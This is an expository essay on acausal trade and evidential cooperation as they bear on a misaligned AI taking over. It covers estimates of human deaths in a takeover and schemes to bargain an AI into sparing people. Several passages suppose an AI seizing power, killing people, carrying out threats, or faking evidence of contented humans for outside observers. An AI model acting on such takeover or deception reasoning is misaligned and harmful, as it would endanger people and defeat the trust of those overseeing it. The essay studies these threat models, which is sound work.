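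He listed other ways the offer could fail. The AI may dismiss the idea that it could be in a simulation, or think of so many possible simulators that it can't guess what they want. It may have goals that no decent civilization would help it achieve. Even if it accepts the offer, it may kill a great many people on its way to power, because it values getting there first more than a few planets.

Leaving people alive also delays the AI's industry. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are also expanding, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Humans would have to offer much more than ten planets to make up for this loss, though he thinks people would still give up a ten-millionth of everything they had to save their friends.

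### Estimates of how many people would survive

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guessed that about half of the people alive would die if misaligned AIs took over, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also counted people as dead if they were changed without their consent so much that they would consider it as bad as dying.

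Sparing people, like sparing weak aliens, would take few resources. Greenblatt expects that protecting them would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and so would use well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI would accept this if it cared slightly about humans, or if aliens it met or distant partners in an acausal trade gave it something in return. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that an AI would have a small motive of this kind, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another.

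Deaths from industry account for 15 of the 25 percentage points in his estimate of extinction risk. The fighting during the takeover adds about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people or remake them add about 4. Acausal trade would mainly affect the risk of deaths from industry. An AI that needs to kill people to win the takeover would hardly give up its chance at the universe in exchange for a few planets.

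In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping humans alive. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would provide the motive, but only if the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody else offered more for a different outcome. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic about industrial expansion, which he gave a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity.

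Other commenters disputed that an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. A billionth of the universe is still at least a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. An AI with linear preferences would likewise compare sparing Earth with the best other use of a galaxy, and a slight preference for humans would never be enough. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources however much else it could do with them. People often care in this way. For example, few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. It is uncertain whether an AI would care in this way, and his critics thought training was unlikely to produce one that did.

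One of those critics also doubted that the highest bidder would want humans living freely on Earth. An AI that scanned everyone's brain could later sell the copies to many kinds of buyer, including curious ones, and could rebuild the solar system if a buyer wanted that. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the winning bid were for something people considered as bad as death. Being copied instead of kept alive would count as survival only for people who accept that a copy is the same person.

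### Sparing humans to impress other powers

An AI might spare its makers, even if it were offered nothing in return, to show the civilizations it expects to meet that it isn't ruthless. Killing its makers can't be undone, and a civilization that learned of it might conclude that the AI is ruthless and refuse to deal with it.

How strongly acausal trade motivates an AI to spare humans depends on its decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory would keep humans only while it expected them to be useful, for instance in a negotiation. One that follows evidential decision theory might take its own restraint as evidence that it will fare well, but it might equally conclude that successful AIs tend to be ruthless. The motive is strongest under functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. Such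 an AI could reason that sparing its creators also makes AIs elsewhere more trustworthy, which matters if it hopes to live alongside them.

All of this depends on distant observers being able to check how the AI treats humans. If faking evidence of contented humans takes less effort than keeping them contented, observers will ignore the evidence, and the AI will have no reason to produce it. The motive also does little to determine how the survivors would live. An AI could keep a small population under close control and show it to visitors for millions of years, and some people would prefer human extinction to that.

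### What the sparing would save

If Soares's figure is right, the Sun is one of roughly 4 × 10^22 stars within reach. In the earlier calculations, an AI takeover in which the AI used all of space scored 0.20, and leaving the solar system to humans would change that score only in the 23rd decimal place. Greenblatt agrees that the future would probably be much worse after a takeover even if nobody died. Matolcsi says that to anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, losing everything but Earth is still a huge tragedy.

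When *p* × *P* only just exceeds 1 − *p*, the winning humans give up as many planets, on average, as the losing ones keep. A total utilitarian who wants as many flourishing planets as possible therefore gains nothing if the winners offer the fewest planets the AI would accept, and loses if they offer more. The trade instead benefits people who particularly want their friends and everybody else on Earth to live.

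That wish affects the choice between takeovers. Many people prefer a human ruler mainly because he would leave most of humanity alive, whereas an AI might not. Greenblatt guesses that half of humanity would survive an AI takeover too. If so, this advantage of human takeover is smaller than it looks, though still very large for those who would die.

Trade could save much more than Earth if the AI's aims were modest. Matolcsi would ask an AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some limited task, to build a successor aligned with humanity, hand over power, and keep enough room for its own purposes. A simulated AI that did this would be certain to survive, one that merely spared humans would have a 50% chance, and one that needlessly harmed them would have at most a 25% chance. If a real AI found this offer persuasive, humans would get back nearly the whole universe. Matolcsi admits that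 the AI might instead conquer everything and then grant eternal life to simulated copies of itself, and he doesn't know which it would choose.

Partners could also compensate an AI for leaving out the worst parts of its plan. Suppose the AI would run its factories with minds that suffer, and that machines without feeling would make 1% fewer paperclips. A civilization that hated suffering could make up for that 1% many times over and still find the trade worthwhile. The AI loses little and the civilization gains a great deal, so value rises even on a strictly impartial count. Matolcsi would similarly offer quite a lot to an AI that promised not to do the things people find most objectionable.

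### Threats and hasty commitments

An agent that can predict how a distant partner would respond to an offer can also predict how it would respond to a threat. A ruler who hates suffering could therefore face the same blackmail from a civilization he will never meet as from a neighbour, and he might give in if he thought such civilizations were common. Greenblatt mentions that, to carry out a threat, an AI might do something worse to humans than kill them. The threat could be its own or one that someone else had hired it to carry out.

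Soares thinks that a capable agent would refuse to give in to threats, because a firm and predictable policy of refusal leaves others with nothing to gain by threatening it. The policy can't stop somebody who rashly vowed to carry out a threat without considering how the agent would respond. Matolcsi wanted to avoid threats in his own scheme, both for moral reasons and because an AI might ignore them. Under his scheme, therefore, even an AI that failed the test would keep running and should be glad it was created.

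Civilizations that can predict each other may also be tempted to commit early. Suppose two of them are dividing gains worth 100 galaxies. If neither has committed, each takes 50. If one has committed to taking 90 and the other predicts this, the other does best to accept 10. If both have committed to taking 90, the deal fails and both get nothing. Let *r* be the probability that the other side has committed. Committing yields 90 × (1 − *r*) on average, and staying flexible yields 10*r* + 50 × (1 − *r*), so committing is better whenever *r* is below 0.8.

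Each side therefore wants to commit before it has thought hard enough to predict the other's commitment. This is called a commitment race. If each side commits with probability 0.8, the deal fails 64% of the time and each gets 18 on average instead of 50. The outcome is worse if they have also committed to punishing a refusal.

Matolcsi's plan depends on an AI committing early, before it understands its position. This helps humans, but other simulators could exploit the same weakness to make worse demands. Greenblatt remarked that AIs swayed by simulations in this way might lose everything they own to other simulators. Matolcsi accepts the risk because humans may get their concession before anyone else makes an offer.

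### Is the AI really the better negotiator?

Davidson counts competence in the AI's favour. An AI able to defeat everyone on Earth could certainly follow the arguments. But taking over the world rewards skill at strategy and deception, and doesn't test decision theory. Matolcsi notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI could be the same. His hope that a young AI could be won over by ten imaginary planets also assumes it would be easy to lead.

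Davidson concedes that a human ruler could follow AI advice, but the ruler would have to ask for it before acting and then believe it. Advice to give up galaxies to beings nobody will ever meet would sound like a scam, and a suspicious dictator would probably refuse. He would lose some good bargains but also avoid bad ones, because distant civilizations have little reason to threaten someone who ignores them.

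Distant partners also have to predict what a human ruler would do. They might work out what an AI with a simple goal would do, but a moody human is harder to model, and a partner who can't tell whether he would keep his side of a trade won't keep theirs. As with treaties, he could get around this by handing the matter to an AI built to serve his wishes, and he would then negotiate as well as that AI does. This requires him to have worked out his wishes and to leave the AI alone afterwards.

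The AI's advantage looks weakest on hasty commitments, because it can rewrite itself so that it never breaks a vow. Its good bargains then become reliable, but it also can't undo its mistakes. Wei Dai's point about the child and the comic books also applies to a human dictator. He can't bind his future self by swearing an oath, so he may still change his mind after his advisers explain the error. He loses that protection once he orders his AIs to enforce the oath against him.

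## Evidential cooperation with distant evolved civilizations

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps distant strangers because its own decision to help is evidence that agents elsewhere who think the same way are also deciding to help, and some of them will benefit what it cares about. Unlike acausal trade, ECL doesn't depend on predicting how a partner would respond to one's policy. For people alive today, the most natural partners are members of other evolved civilizations who face similar choices before their civilization has built a superintelligence.

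### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer it without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. They know from the letter that Hofstadter picked people who think alike about unusual problems like this one. If *c* is a participant's acausal influence on each of the others, cooperating means giving up $5 for an expected gain of 19 × $2 × *c*, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *c* is above about 0.13.

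On Earth we usually know so much about other people that our own choice tells us little more about theirs. Oesterheld argues that inhabitants of distant civilizations are in a situation much more like the game if four conditions hold.

The universe has to be large enough to contain a great many agents. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory with this result, including one that merely makes space infinite. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, lists two other possibilities. Our universe may be one of many bubbles that cosmic inflation keeps producing, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be right. Any one of the three would be enough. The later version, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, cites a calculation by Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk that gives a probability of 98.6% or 46.2%, depending on the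 starting assumptions, that space is exactly flat, and therefore infinite. Aldred considers these figures contentious. The writers also disagree about whether a finite universe, without bubbles or branches, would hold enough agents.

Evidential cooperation requires some of those agents to reason as we do. Oesterheld argues that acting on a reason tells you nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. For example, someone who cooperates because of Hofstadter's argument learns nothing about what people who dismiss it will do. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. But if a billion others do, and our cooperating is evidence that raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. Agents also can't exempt themselves and still expect similar agents to cooperate. A participant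 called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but his reasons for adopting it would lead Dana to exempt Dana.

The agents also need universe-wide values, and these values have to differ, since agents who want the same things would already be helping one another. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* requires that a large enough impact beyond our light cone would dominate a person's choice, which excludes anyone whose concern for distant places soon reaches a limit.

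Finally, the agents need a decision theory that takes into account what a choice is evidence of, as well as what it causes. Oesterheld's argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory in particular, because most other non-causal theories also recommend cooperating in the game.

Cooperation is most valuable when agents can help others while giving up little of what they want themselves. In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where hardly any is left. It can reduce suffering slightly further, which is worth 1 to it, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of wars and miserable animals, and could relieve that misery without giving up much art. If the two agents think alike, each has reason to do what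 the other would like.

Oesterheld also calculates how far this cooperation should go. Suppose *n* agents with unrelated goals always decide alike, and each can produce either *b*<sub>u</sub> units for its own goal or *b*<sub>other</sub> units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each receives *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> units on average, so helping is better whenever this is greater than *b*<sub>u</sub>. An agent's own values then get no priority over anybody else's. Oesterheld warns that the perfect symmetry in this case is unrealistic.

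### How it differs from acausal trade

An agent practising ECL can sensibly help others without knowing whether they will do their part, and even if they could never help it in return. Nguyen and colleagues describe three agents who make decisions in very similar ways, each able to give money only to the next one in a circle. Agent A gives by clapping her hands, while the others give by different actions. If she thinks of her choice as "give or keep", the others probably frame theirs the same way. Her giving to the second agent is then evidence that the third will give to her. Civilizations with very different technologies could likewise face the same abstract decision of whether to commit to helping others who cooperate in this way.

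A commenter under *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections, noticed that learning a lot about a partner seems good for trade and bad for ECL, and suspected that the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge. Oesterheld's version of the game with a devious postal worker supports this. The worker has become almost perfect at predicting the answers and tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own answer no longer tells you much about theirs, so you compare $2 for cooperating with $7 for defecting, and defect. The worker tells everyone something similar, so nearly everyone defects. Learning what distant agents want therefore helps you benefit them, but you lose the reason to do so if you learn what they will choose.

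His remedy is updatelessness, which means following the policy one would have committed to before getting the information. Someone who had resolved to cooperate whatever the postal worker said would still have reason to expect similar people to have resolved the same. This matters for any ruler with advanced AI, who might eventually predict distant civilizations well enough to lose the reason for helping them.

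The same commenter thought commitment races made little sense for ECL alone. If similar agents decide alike, deciding to grab 90 of 100 galaxies is evidence that the others are doing the same, so going first gives no advantage. Weak correlation between their decisions gives only weak protection against such races.

### Choosing a common goal without talking

Agents who want to cooperate must still decide how much to do for whom. Oesterheld illustrates this with three people who can send one another cake but can't talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. All three are better off if the first ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But many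 other divisions also make everyone better off, and the players can't tell which one the others have in mind.

He argues that they should all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Weights biased towards oneself would waste opportunities. If two agents can each either gain *x* or give the other slightly more than *x*, biased agents will both take *x*, though each would have gained more if both had given. Neutral weights are harder to find, because units of utility are arbitrary. The second player's preferences are the same whether a strawberry cake scores 4 and a vanilla cake 1, or 400 and 100, but the larger numbers would make that player dominate the sum.

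*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) turns this into a formal bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. It shows that cooperators can reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein argues against setting the weights by putting every utility function on a standard scale, such as one where each agent's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1. He suggests instead that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains. If one deal gives two civilizations gains of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, the first has the larger sum (10 against 8) but the second has the larger product (16 against 9). Multiplying one civilization's units by 100 multiplies both products by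 100, so the ranking by product stays the same.

Treutlein also checks whether agents who reason evidentially could settle on this outcome. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. In a "dependency equilibrium", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, each player takes the action they expect to go best, treating their own choice as evidence about what the others will do. Two copies who both give in the money game are in a dependency equilibrium, although neither makes the causally best choice. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium too. Cooperators could therefore end up there, but the proof doesn't make this likely, because both copies keeping their money is also a dependency equilibrium.

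In the report's toy examples, the gains from trade shrink as an agent becomes less confident that its partner exists. The Nash solution is also sometimes unstable, because a subgroup of cooperators could do better by cooperating only among themselves. It is also unclear what each agent would have done without ECL. Any measure of the gains depends on that baseline, and distant civilizations have no way to agree on it.

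### Weak influence over very many agents

A numerical model by Nguyen and colleagues has a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or divide $3 equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice changes the probability that another agent does the same by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

If you take the dollar, about 20 more like-minded agents also take theirs, and your values get about $21. If you share, about 990 more agents with other values also share. Each sends 1% of its $3 to your values, because 1% of the agents hold them, which adds up to $29.70. Smaller contributions from like-minded agents bring the total to about $30, so sharing is better.

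If both influences were halved, sharing would still yield more, about $15 compared with $11. In a larger population, the dollar you take yourself becomes negligible, and the result depends only on the ratio of your influence over agents with other values to your influence over agents with your own values. In this example, sharing is better only if that ratio is above about a third, and the model assumes it is a half.

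In a large universe, weak influence over others is enough to make sharing worthwhile only because many agents hold your values. If you were the only one who did, a larger population would add cooperators but also more recipients for them to choose among, so your expected share wouldn't grow. You would receive roughly $3 multiplied by your influence over each of the others, so that influence would have to exceed a third before sharing beat taking the dollar.

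### Finnveden's model

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more we should care about making a misaligned AI behave well towards distant civilizations if we accept ECL. We might try to keep the AI from becoming spiteful, give it porous values or stop it from making rash early commitments. Finnveden models all such efforts by comparing a benefit of 1 unit to the values of a randomly chosen civilization with a benefit of *x* units to our own values.

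Civilization *i* has two numbers:

- *v*(*i*) is the overlap between its values and ours. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 we care half as much about a benefit to its values as about the same benefit to ours.
- *c*(*i*) is our acausal influence on it, the probability that its decision follows ours. Otherwise its decision is independent of ours.

Without ECL, we care about the random civilization only as far as its values overlap with ours. The benefit is worth *f*, the average of *v*(*i*), and we should favour our own values whenever *x* is greater than *f*.

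With ECL, each choice also indicates what others choose. If we benefit ourselves, each civilization becomes more likely by *c*(*i*) to benefit itself by *x*, which is worth *x* × *v*(*i*) to us. All these choices together are worth

*x* × ∑ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).

If we benefit a random civilization, each of the others becomes more likely by *c*(*i*) to do likewise. Each such choice is worth *f* to us, for a total of

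*f* × ∑ *c*(*i*).

Our own single choice is negligible next to the sums. We should therefore favour our own values only when *x* is greater than

*f* × ∑ *c*(*i*) / ∑ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).

This is the new weight on a benefit to a random civilization. To see what determines it, let *a* be our average influence on civilizations weighted by overlap, and *b* our average influence weighted by lack of overlap:

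*a* = ∑ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / ∑ *v*(*i*) and *b* = ∑ *c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / ∑ (1 − *v*(*i*)).

With *N* civilizations, ∑ *v*(*i*) is *Nf* and ∑ (1 − *v*(*i*)) is *N*(1 − *f*). The sum of *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) is then *Nfa*, and the sum of all *c*(*i*) is *Nfa* + *N*(1 − *f*)*b*. Putting these into the weight gives

*f* × (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*) / (*fa*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*b*/*a*).

Caring about aliens' values directly contributes *f* to the total weight, and ECL contributes the rest. Dividing the total by *f* shows that ECL multiplies the weight by 1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*b*/*a*).

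A made-up case shows the same thing with whole civilizations. Suppose 18 out of 100 fully share our values and 82 share none of them, and our influence is 0.003 on each of the 18 and 0.001 on each of the 82. Favouring ourselves is worth 18 × 0.003 = 0.054 for each unit of *x*. Benefiting random civilizations is worth 0.18 × (0.054 + 0.082), or about 0.0245. These are equal when *x* is about 0.45, so ECL raises the weight from 0.18 to about 0.45.

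Finnveden's own inputs lead to the same figures. He gives a one-third chance that on reflection he will hold fairly simple values, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. He gives the other two-thirds to complex values shaped by human history, in which case he would value benefits to distant evolved civilizations a tenth as much as benefits to his own values. The average *f* is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10, or about 18%. He says he feels pretty clueless about *b*/*a* and picks one third.

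ECL then makes helping a random civilization about 2.5 times as important as before. Finnveden calls the inputs wild guesses and the numbers terrible, and suspects that more thought would lead him to a factor between 1.5 and 10. He deliberately does not estimate the baseline value that this factor multiplies. If efforts to improve an AI's conduct towards aliens were nearly worthless without ECL, they would still be nearly worthless at 2.5 times that value.

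ECL affects the two kinds of values differently, which averaging over them hides. With simple values, where *f* is a third, ECL raises the weight from 0.33 to 0.56, a factor of 1.7. With complex values, it raises the weight from 0.10 to 0.40, a factor of 4. People who already care a lot about aliens' values therefore gain little extra reason from ECL, while people who care little may gain a great deal. Finnveden notes that averaging over one's moral uncertainty like this is by no means an obvious choice.

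The 18% covers only evolved civilizations with universe-wide values. Those with local values have no reason to practise ECL, so Finnveden gives them a *c*(*i*) of zero. For this calculation, he also gives zero to civilizations controlled by misaligned AIs. Civilizations with a *c*(*i*) of zero drop out of both sums, so they can't change the factor, but they can still lower the starting weight. If half of the possible beneficiaries had a *c*(*i*) of zero and no overlap with us, the weight would rise from 0.09 to about 0.23.

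The model also assumes that other civilizations face a choice like ours, with a similar *x*. Finnveden thinks this is a bit shaky but good enough for a first attempt. The assumption fails if Earth has an unusually good or bad opportunity to help others. The calculation would also miss most of what matters if the main beneficiaries were something too strange for us to imagine, rather than evolved species or the AIs they build.

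### Do we correlate mainly with those who share our values?

The least certain input is *b*/*a*. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a key reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too.

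In Finnveden's terms, DiGiovanni expects *b*/*a* to be small. As *b*/*a* approaches zero, so do the second term of the weight and the effect of ECL. The table shows how quickly this happens for Finnveden's *f* and for someone who cares much less about aliens' values.

| *b*/*a* | Weight if *f* = 0.18 | Factor | Weight if *f* = 0.02 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 17 |
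| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

When *b* equals *a*, the weight is 1 and we should treat others' values as our own, as Oesterheld found for perfectly correlated agents. At an *f* of 0.18, the bottom of Finnveden's range requires a *b*/*a* of about 0.11. At the same *f*, the top of the range, a factor of 10, would require us to correlate more with those who differ from us than with those who don't. Without that pattern of correlation, a factor of 10 requires caring less about aliens' values than Finnveden guesses he would.

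Buhler makes a fuller version of the objection in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). He has since said that it may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler accepts ECL in theory but thinks that people overlook how much two agents must have in common before one's choice is evidence about the other's. In his view, they must process information similarly and have seen compatible evidence, as well as share a decision theory.

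Buhler imagines Alice playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after lunch against two opponents. One is herself before lunch. The other is an agent elsewhere in the multiverse who also believes in this kind of cooperation but has no common origin with her. Almost anyone would bet that her choice is better evidence about her earlier self's choice, though even the two versions of Alice might choose differently because of a change of mood. Buhler concludes that correlations between decisions usually come from a common origin, and that the same genes and experiences also shape what people value.

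Oesterheld doubted that we correlate only with near-copies, because a decision theory is compatible with a vast range of minds and goals. Nguyen and colleagues add that successful agents everywhere may converge on similar ways of reasoning, because those ways work, and that some of them will discover something like ECL. They call the size of the ratio "highly contested", although Nguyen thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. In support of his guess, Finnveden cites an argument for acting as though one correlates with agents who aren't exact copies. A reader objected that such agents might still share one's values, in which case the argument gives no reason to act differently.

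The lunch example shows that influence is strongest over near-copies, but near-copies are so rare that this doesn't settle *b*/*a*. Suppose that for every near-copy of ours with a *c* of 1 there are a billion strangers with a *c* of one in a hundred million, and that 18% of the strangers share our values. The strangers together count as much as ten near-copies, and ECL multiplies the weight by about 3.9. If the influence over each stranger were ten times weaker, the factor would be about 1.7, and if a thousand times weaker, about 1.01. So *b*/*a* depends on whether influence falls faster than the number of agents rises as we consider less similar minds, and nobody in this debate has more than intuition about that.

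Buhler mostly treats correlation as all or nothing. That alone doesn't save his conclusion, because a small probability of full correlation counts the same as a weak correlation in an expected-value calculation. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the chances are independent, the box almost certainly holds many blue balls. But if the doubt is about whether unlike minds can correlate at all, the chances aren't independent. Either there is a great deal of influence or there is none, and someone who acts on ECL is betting that there is a great deal.

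The influence might also be negative, so that helping others makes them less likely to help. Oesterheld thinks this implausible, because learning that one agent cooperated would normally make us expect more cooperation from the rest. Negative correlation is also limited mathematically, because if *A* always does the opposite of *B*, and *B* the opposite of *C*, then *A* and *C* always agree. Among *n* agents choosing between two options, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but cannot be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is practically zero for a large population.

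### Knowing whom one would be helping

Buhler also worries that if our correlates don't share our values, we have no idea what they do value, so someone who guesses is more likely to waste resources than to gain from trade. Oesterheld admits that our ignorance makes it impractical to derive a position on abortion or the death penalty from what agents across the multiverse want. Buhler thinks we can't get even rough guidance, because the agents we correlate with need not be typical of all cooperators.

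Nguyen and colleagues think we can still make broad guesses. Agents who practise ECL probably want more resources and would welcome chances to trade, so making future AIs cooperative should help many of them whatever else they want. We could make better guesses later, when we know more. Finnveden's setup also avoids part of the problem, because we never have to identify our correlates. We do something that is good for civilizations in general, they do the same, and some of what they do benefits values like ours. This works only for actions that are good for a wide range of civilizations, such as making an AI less spiteful.

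### Correlations that nobody can measure

Oesterheld notes that correlations between decisions make sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief, so we can't get the numbers *c*(*i*) by counting how often two civilizations agree. If we watched two similar agents repeatedly make the same choice, the data would show no correlation, because neither choice would vary. The correlation is how much learning one choice would change our expectations about the other. One careful person could therefore put *b*/*a* at 1/2 and another at 1/200, and no observation would show which was right.

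Oesterheld doesn't think this makes the numbers arbitrary. He expects the right correlations to follow from a correct account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, though he admits that nobody has such an account and that it would probably depend on one's starting assumptions. Meanwhile, we have usable intuitions. If we see Anna hurt her right arm and bandage it with her left hand, we expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage it with his right hand, not to copy her movements or bandage Anna. But we have watched people all our lives and have never observed an alien, so the success of these intuitions with Anna and Bob is only weak evidence that they work for minds from another planet.

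Buhler says his own estimates depend on his mood. On an ambitious day he would look for reasons to think that an opponent's decision is linked to his, and on other days he would assume it isn't and defect. He expects that the vast majority of people who accept superrationality would not arrive at the method he uses on ambitious days. If so, estimating *c*(*i*) may itself make agents less alike, and so reduce the influence they are trying to estimate.

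### The causal decision theorist's objection

Causal decision theorists reject the argument, just as they keep their unit in the money game. They would help a distant civilization only as far as they care about its values, so they would leave the weight at *f*, or 0.18 on Finnveden's guess. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it, but reports that professional philosophers lean the other way. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers about Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor rewards people who pass up a sure gain. About 30% took the causal side and 20% the evidential side, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take the causal side.

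Critics often say that evidential reasoners confuse getting evidence of a good outcome with causing one. In a thought experiment, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum, while chewing itself protects the throat. Someone who gave up gum to avoid evidence of having the gene would be more likely to die. Helping aliens in order to get evidence that they are generous looks like the same mistake.

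Oesterheld has two replies. First, a gene causes the decision in the gum case, whereas in ECL two agents decide alike because they reason alike. Several decision theories treat the two cases differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating. Second, even a strict evidential decision theorist might chew. People in the study presumably chewed because of a craving, but someone who decides after reading the study already knows why they are choosing, so the choice is little evidence about their genes.

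A causal decision theorist can reach a limited form of cooperation by planning ahead. If you knew that somebody would copy you tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, you could train yourself today to cooperate, and this would cause every copy to cooperate. Such training wouldn't help with an alien civilization that arose independently, since our commitments can't cause anything there. The one exception Oesterheld allows is for people in branches that have yet to split from ours, if the many-worlds interpretation is right. They will inherit whatever commitments we make now, so even a causal decision theorist has some reason to commit to cooperating with them.

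## Whether evidential cooperation gives AI takeover or human takeover some value

Finnveden assumed that we have no influence on the choices of misaligned AIs when working out how much ECL should make us care about evolved aliens. If our choices are evidence about theirs, ECL gives us a reason to put some weight on what misaligned AIs want. An AI takeover would then have some value, even if the AI filled the reachable universe with paperclips.

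### Why an AI's success might be partly good

Suppose the AI that takes over Earth wants paperclips everywhere. In a large enough universe, AIs with the same goal control other regions, and paperclips made here matter to them even though they will never see them. Some of those AIs may accept ECL. If people on Earth decide to give paperclips some weight, and that decision is evidence about how such AIs decide, we should expect more of them to give some weight to our values, perhaps by leaving a few of their galaxies to happy creatures. The paperclips are still worthless from an impartial point of view, so any value comes from what the distant AIs do in return. Misaligned AIs easily meet ECL's requirement that partners want different things.

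It is much less clear that misaligned AIs are similar enough to us for evidential cooperation to apply. Finnveden counts an AI that faithfully serves a strange alien species as aligned, so benefiting it amounts to benefiting evolved aliens. He thinks misaligned AIs probably have minds less like ours than evolved aliens do, and face decisions less like ours. People today are deciding how to build powerful AI without knowing how it will turn out, and an evolved species elsewhere may well face the same decision. An AI that has already taken over is deciding what to do with the galaxies it controls. Finnveden is unsure whether evidential cooperation tells us to care about distant AIs at all, though he thinks he might conclude on reflection that cooperating with them is as reasonable as cooperating with evolved species.

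Let *w* be the weight that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives to an AI's goals, relative to a weight of 1 for our own values. If we care nothing for those goals in themselves, a world in which the AI takes over is worth *w* instead of nothing, and preventing the takeover is worth 1 − *w* instead of 1. Finnveden would be surprised if *w* were above a half, so he calls the effect minor. It also applies mainly to AIs that have universe-wide values and are sympathetic to ECL, and many AIs may have neither trait. If *w* were 0.1 for AIs with both traits and 0 for others, and a quarter of possible takeovers involved AIs with both, ECL would reduce the average value of preventing a takeover by 2.5%.

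ECL also makes human extinction look less bad, since it gives more weight to the aliens who would use some of the space we left. Finnveden estimates that about a third of that space would stay empty without us. That falls to about a tenth if there is a two-thirds chance that intelligence evolves on Earth again. Even for someone who cared as much about aliens' values as their own, preventing extinction would then be at most ten times less important, and Finnveden expects the actual reduction to be less than half. Since ECL lowers the priority of both dangers, it changes the choice between working on one and working on the other less than either figure suggests.

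Under evidential cooperation, our decision to be generous has value because it is evidence that distant AIs are generous too. A takeover that happens despite everybody's best efforts involves no such decision, so it would give us no evidence about their generosity. Takeover is also a wasteful way of being generous. People who stayed in control could do small things to further the goals of distant AIs whenever this took little away from their own aims, and would have the same reason to expect favours in return.

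Humans can also cooperate with the AIs they build. Redwood Research suggests on its blog that one reason to keep promises to misaligned AIs is that breaking them might "decorrelate" us from civilizations that keep theirs, and discourage those civilizations from trading with us. A reader found it unclear how anyone could decorrelate themselves from another civilization. An evidential decision theorist could reply that breaking a promise is evidence that we were never much like the promise-keepers, rather than a cause of the difference, and so gives us reason to expect less from them.

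### Handing over control on purpose

In 2018, an alignment researcher gave a different argument for letting some unaligned AIs have the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, which summarises his case, starts with his distinction between an AI whose preferences are morally desirable and one that can suffer and so deserves our concern. He worried that compassionate people would confuse the two and let an AI do what it liked with the universe because they cared about how it felt.

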